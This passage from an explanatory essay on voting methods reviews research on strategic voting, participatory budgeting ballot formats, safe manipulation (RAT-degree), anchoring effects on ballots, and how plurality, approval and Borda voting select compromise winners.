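Some Alaskans did reason this way in that November's Senate race. Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican, faced Kelly Tshibaka, whom Donald Trump had endorsed, and Patricia Chesbro, a Democrat. Democrats had reason to fear that Murkowski might be eliminated early and that Chesbro would then lose to Tshibaka. Sinclair and colleagues asked respondents to rank the candidates and, separately, to say whom they preferred in each two-way contest. Among Democrats and independents, 21 percent ranked Murkowski first and said they had considered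 who could win.

Most Democrats who ranked Murkowski first were probably sincere, because Democrats preferred her to Chesbro by 60 to 39 percent in a question that wasn't about their ballots. Only 8 percent of Democrats ranked Murkowski first while preferring Chesbro, about a fifth of those who preferred him. Their compromises were unnecessary, since Murkowski had 43 percent of first choices and Chesbro had 11 percent.

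## Designing ballots for voters with limited time and information

In participatory budgeting, a city lets residents vote on which public projects to fund with part of its budget. A voter may face twenty or more proposals, most of which she has never heard of, so the form of the ballot matters a lot. Cities have used very different ballots. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from several of them. Rome let residents approve up to three projects, and Warsaw up to fifteen. Kraków asked them to rank three, and Gdańsk gave them five points to divide among projects.

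### Six ways to fill in a budget ballot

Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, compared six formats with just over 1,800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took real projects from budgeting votes around the world, placed them on the map of an invented city, and gave each participant a home there. Each participant voted once, on 10 or 20 projects, in one of these ways:

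- approving up to five projects;
- approving every project worth more than 10 points, if she had 100 to share out;
- choosing a set of projects that fits the budget, known as knapsack voting;
- ranking all the projects by value;
- ranking them all by value for money;
- dividing 100 points among them.

Approving up to five projects took the least time, and ranking by value for money took the most. Participants also rated approving up to five as significantly easier than every other format except dividing points. Surprisingly, they rated it best at capturing their preferences, although a points ballot contains all the information in an approval ballot and more. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have confused expressiveness with ease, or never thought about other formats, since each participant saw only one.

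The researchers also asked participants simple questions about the vote they had just cast. On average, about 77% passed. People who had ranked the projects remembered their votes best, although ranking was not the quickest method. Those who had approved some projects came next, and those who had divided points did worst.

Yang and colleagues object that no city asks residents to rank 20 projects, and that people who have used one format cannot compare it with others. They had 180 students in Zurich fill in six ballots on the same 24 projects. The students found approving and ranking easiest, and thought the ballots that asked them to rank five projects or divide ten points captured their preferences best. When asked what a city should use, they clearly favoured ranking five. The two studies suggest that ranking becomes a burden mainly when the list is long. However, the students all used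 the formats in the same order, with ranking fifth, so they had already thought about the projects four times before ranking them.

Both of those studies used fictional budgeting votes, but *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) used records from an online platform that has hosted more than 150 real ones, mostly in the United States. Voters took more time when the ballot was longer, listed more projects or allowed more choices, but they did not abandon it more often. This is encouraging, though the organisers chose each ballot's length, and participants are usually a small and perhaps unusually patient share of residents. An online form can also catch the marking errors that cause trouble on ranked paper ballots.

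The format also affects what people choose. In 17 of these elections, some voters filled in both an approval ballot and a knapsack ballot. The average cost of the projects they chose was significantly higher under approval in 13 elections and significantly lower in two. Yet the most expensive project each voter chose cost about the same on average under both formats. Gelauff and Goel explain that after picking her favourites, a knapsack voter can spend the remaining budget only on something cheap. In all but one of these elections, the knapsack ballot came after the approval ballot and did not count, so some voters may have taken less care over it. But a voter could easily fill in both ballots honestly and still choose different projects.

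### How much a cautious strategist must know

A designer may also want to reduce voters' temptation to misreport their preferences. No acceptable method removes it entirely, but a voter who knows little about the other votes may be afraid to misreport. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) studies a voter who refuses to take any risk. She will cast an insincere ballot only if it is a *safe manipulation*, meaning that, given the votes she knows, it never produces a worse result for her than her sincere ballot, however the remaining voters vote, and sometimes produces a better one.

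Hartman and colleagues measure a voting method's resistance to manipulation by the smallest number of other votes a voter would have to know to be able to manipulate it safely. They call this number the RAT-degree, where RAT stands for risk-avoiding truthfulness.

Suppose one of nine voters in a plurality election prefers A to B and B to C, and knows that four of the others will vote for B and two for C. She can safely switch her vote from A to B, because A can't win. He gets only three votes even if she and the last two voters all choose him. If those two both vote for C instead, her vote for B turns a tie between B and C into a win for B.

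If a voter who prefers A knows only five of the other eight votes, four for B and one for C, the remaining three might all be for A. Her sincere vote would then tie A with B, and voting for anyone else would let B win outright.

For large electorates, Hartman and colleagues prove that plurality requires a voter to know just over half of the votes. For all methods that give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, including Borda, the number of votes she must know lies between roughly that figure and the number of voters divided by the number of candidates. Anti-plurality voting, in which everyone votes against one candidate and the one with the fewest votes against him wins, is at the lower end. With 100 voters and five candidates, a plurality voter would need to know 51 other votes, but an anti-plurality voter only about 20. If those 20 are all against the candidate she likes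 least, he has no chance, and she can safely vote against somebody else.

Ranking voting methods by how many opportunities they give for manipulation can produce a very different order from ranking them by how much a voter must know to manipulate them. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, considers a rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative. Earlier research had shown that this rule can offer the fewest opportunities among methods that use only first choices, treat all voters alike and let every option win in some circumstances. But knowing how one other person will vote can be enough to exploit it.

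Suppose three housemates will keep their kitchen white unless all three name the same new colour. One of them likes green best, then blue, then white, and learns that another will name blue. If she names green, the kitchen will stay white. If she names blue, it will be painted blue if the third housemate agrees and stay white otherwise, so naming blue can't leave her worse off.

Yoshimura also proves an upper limit for methods that use only first choices. If such a method treats voters alike, elects any candidate whom every voter puts first, and never makes a winner lose because a voter switched to him, its RAT-degree is at most half the number of voters, rounded up. A method reaches this limit if it also elects any candidate whom a majority puts first.

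Plurality's high score is hard to reconcile with how people vote. Many of the British voters with a reason to desert their favourite did so, though hardly any of them can have known how half the constituency would vote. They acted on a rough idea of the race and accepted that they might be wrong.

The RAT-degree depends heavily on the assumption that voters refuse all risk, as an idea discussed by Hartman and colleagues shows. If there is a small chance that a randomly drawn ballot decides the election, no manipulation is safe, because any insincere ballot might be drawn. They doubt that the public would accept such a lottery in an important election. The lottery would also do little to discourage ordinary strategic voters. In the first section's plurality example, the voter gained 0.0042 units by switching from A to B. If 10,000 people vote and the lottery decides one election in a thousand,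 her ballot is drawn in one election in ten million. She then loses 4 units by having switched, which makes her average loss 0.0000004 units. The RAT-degree is therefore more informative about small committees, where members may know exactly how some colleagues will vote, than about elections in which everyone relies on polls.

### The order in which voters meet the candidates

A voter short of time may judge each candidate against those she has already seen, rather than compare every candidate with every other. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model a voter who looks at the candidates one at a time. She approves a candidate if she finds him acceptable and prefers him to everyone she has approved so far, and she never changes an earlier decision.

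In their example, five people vote on projects *a* and *b*. All five find both projects acceptable, but two prefer *a* and three prefer *b*. If they each see their favourite first, they approve only that project, and *b* wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees *a* first, all five approve *a*, and the three who prefer *b* also approve *b*. Project *a* then wins by five to three, although nobody's preferences have changed.

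Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that no method of counting approvals avoids this problem, unless it ignores the ballots and always gives the same result. Their companion paper, *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), shows that ranked ballots partly solve it. The voter keeps candidates in the same way but also ranks the ones she has kept. Her favourite always comes first, whatever order she meets the candidates in. That order therefore can't affect the result if the method uses only first choices, as plurality does. The paper also proves that the order can affect the result under any other method.

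The order in which voters meet the candidates can also change the winner under instant-runoff voting. Suppose four people like A best, three like B best, and two rank C first, B second and A third but find all three acceptable. These two stop looking once they reach C, and rank only the candidates they have met. C has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. If the two voters meet C first, they rank nobody else, and A beats B by four votes to three. If they meet B before C, they rank B second, so their votes transfer to B, who wins by five to four. If they meet A before C, they rank A second and leave out B, whom they prefer to A, and A wins by six to three.

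Nobody has shown that voters behave this way, and the model is extreme. If the order of 24 projects is unrelated to a voter's preferences, the model predicts that she will approve fewer than four on average, even if she finds them all acceptable. When the Zurich students could approve as many of the 24 as they liked, they approved 10.6 on average. They had read the whole list beforehand, which may have weakened any anchoring, but even anchoring much weaker than the model assumes could decide a close election.

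One remedy is to show each voter the candidates in a different random order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou reply that this may look less transparent and uniform, and that a method should perhaps give the right result every time, not just on average. In a large electorate, though, random orders would remove most of the advantage of any place on the list. Under their model, each voter would approve her second choice half the time, when she saw him before her favourite. In the five-person example, *b* would lead by an average of 4 approvals to 3.5. Voters would still leave out acceptable candidates, but whoever arranges the list could no longer pick the winner.

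### Good winners from insincere votes

A voting method may still elect a good candidate when voters compromise. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. Each voter placed a value on every candidate and had an imprecise idea of each candidate's support. For each set of assumptions, Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections and counted how often the winner was the candidate with the highest total value to the electorate. Under plurality, this candidate won significantly more often when voters maximised their expected benefit than when they voted sincerely. Approval voting often elected this candidate under both kinds of behaviour.

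Strategic voting can help because it reveals how strongly people hold their preferences. In the first section's example, the voter did best to abandon her trailing favourite for B when B was worth 6 to her, but not when B was worth 2. If many people face similar choices, a candidate they like nearly as much as their favourite gains many of their votes, while one they barely tolerate gains few. Sincere plurality votes show only which candidate each voter likes most.

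The advantage of approval voting over plurality depends on what voters know. In some simulations, voters had information only about first choices, and many abandoned a favourite who seemed certain to lose for someone they barely preferred to their last choice. Plurality did clearly worse than approval under these conditions. It did almost as well as approval when voters also had some idea of how strongly the electorate liked each candidate and did not switch to anyone they barely preferred to their last choice. Polls of voting intentions alone don't show how strongly people like each candidate.

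Real voters also make mistakes that Lehtinen's simulated voters do not. In the online plurality experiments, some people voted for their last choice because he led the poll, so their votes are no use for judging how strongly they liked anyone. Approval voting has a weakness too, because it becomes sincere plurality voting if everyone marks only one name. That happened in the simulations only when voters were unrealistically sure of the result, but two thirds of voters in the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary marked one name, whatever their reasons.

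A winner can also be judged by majority preference rather than total value. Suppose 51 people value A at 10 and B at 9, while 49 value A at 0 and B at 10. A majority prefers A, but B's total is 949 and A's is only 510. Lehtinen would elect B here, and reports that strategic voting usually makes the candidate with the highest total win more often and the Condorcet winner less often. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would count some of those results as failures.

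Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, tested real people, 5,820 of them in three experiments. Each electorate had three groups of voters, whose payments depended on the winning option:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours group 1 | 95 | 55 | 45 |
| Favours group 2 | 45 | 95 | 55 |
| Favours group 3 | 55 | 45 | 95 |
| Equal split | 65 | 65 | 65 |
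| Highest total | 90 | 80 | 40 |

Some elections left out one of the last two options. In groups of six, with two people in each role, those options won this percentage of elections:

| Available besides the three group favourites | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 38.9 | 74.2 | 96.7 |
| Highest total | 33.1 | 55.0 | 38.3 |
| Both (wins by either) | 45.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 |

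The results were similar in larger electorates. In one election with 1,200 voters and all five options, each group's favourite got at least 263 plurality votes, compared with 196 for the equal split and 188 for the option with the highest total. On approval ballots, the same voters gave the highest-total option 692 approvals, the equal split 655, and each group's favourite at most 551.

Insincere votes clearly helped the equal split here. It would have received no plurality votes if everyone had voted for the option that paid them most, but in the groups of six it received 28 percent when it was the only alternative to the group favourites. Some of this support came from generosity, but when a single person's ranking would decide the outcome, no more than 13 percent of participants ever ranked the equal split above their own best-paid option.

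The equal split is a better example of a compromise than the option with the highest total payment. When both were available, approval voting elected the highest-total option 58 percent of the time, while Borda elected the equal split 65 percent of the time. The highest-total option pays group 3 less than any other option does. It would also lose a two-way vote against group 1's favourite, because groups 1 and 3 would both earn more from that. When Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier changed the payments so that the highest-total option benefited only one group, approval voting elected the equal split most often, so approval voters were not simply ignoring group 3.

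### Making sincerity safe or making compromise work

Plurality protects the result from the order of the list and makes safe manipulation hard, but it elected the equal split much less often than approval or Borda did. This conflict is difficult to avoid. If voters are sincere, a method can find an option that everybody ranks second only by asking for more than first choices, but under Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model, the order of the list can change everything on the ballot except the first choice.

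When voters can fill in an honest ballot without regret, they don't need to spend time studying polls. They also don't lose influence to people who are better at strategy, as poorer voters in Britain seem to under plurality, and the results show more clearly what people wanted. Approval voting and instant-runoff voting each make sincere voting partly safe. Under approval voting, a voter can always approve her favourite without hurting that candidate, and under instant-runoff voting, ranking a second choice cannot hurt the first. Making strategy hard to compute isn't enough, since Dellis and Kröger's participants often gave insincere rankings that did them no good.

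Voters who rank options honestly can still elect a poor winner. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier asked participants in the groups of six for a full ranking at the end, under rules that gave them no reason to lie, and counted the rankings by instant runoff. The equal split and the highest-total option together won no more than 12 percent of elections under any of the payment schemes, because few people ranked either first and both were usually eliminated early. The experimenters had designed these two options to be widely acceptable second choices, so this is an especially hard test for instant-runoff voting. Participants might also have ranked the options differently in a real instant-runoff election.

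Some voters will compromise under any acceptable voting method, which is a reason to choose one that works well when they do. It makes sense to judge methods by the winners they produce from the ballots people actually cast, rather than by how many of those ballots are sincere. Plurality looks better by this standard than its critics usually allow, but only if voters have good information and act on it together. In the Iowa experiments, the majority did badly when a poll showed its two candidates level.

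Differences in skill can also affect whose second preferences are counted. All of Lehtinen's strategic voters calculate in the same way, so a strong second preference is equally likely to appear in the count whoever holds it. If richer voters compromise more readily than poorer ones, the count will include more of their second choices.

Approval voting makes some of these mistakes less harmful. If a plurality voter wrongly decides that her favourite has no chance, she votes for someone else, and if enough of his supporters do the same, he loses an election he could have won. With approval voting, the same mistake only leads her to add a second name, so her favourite keeps all his approvals, though the other candidate may now overtake him.
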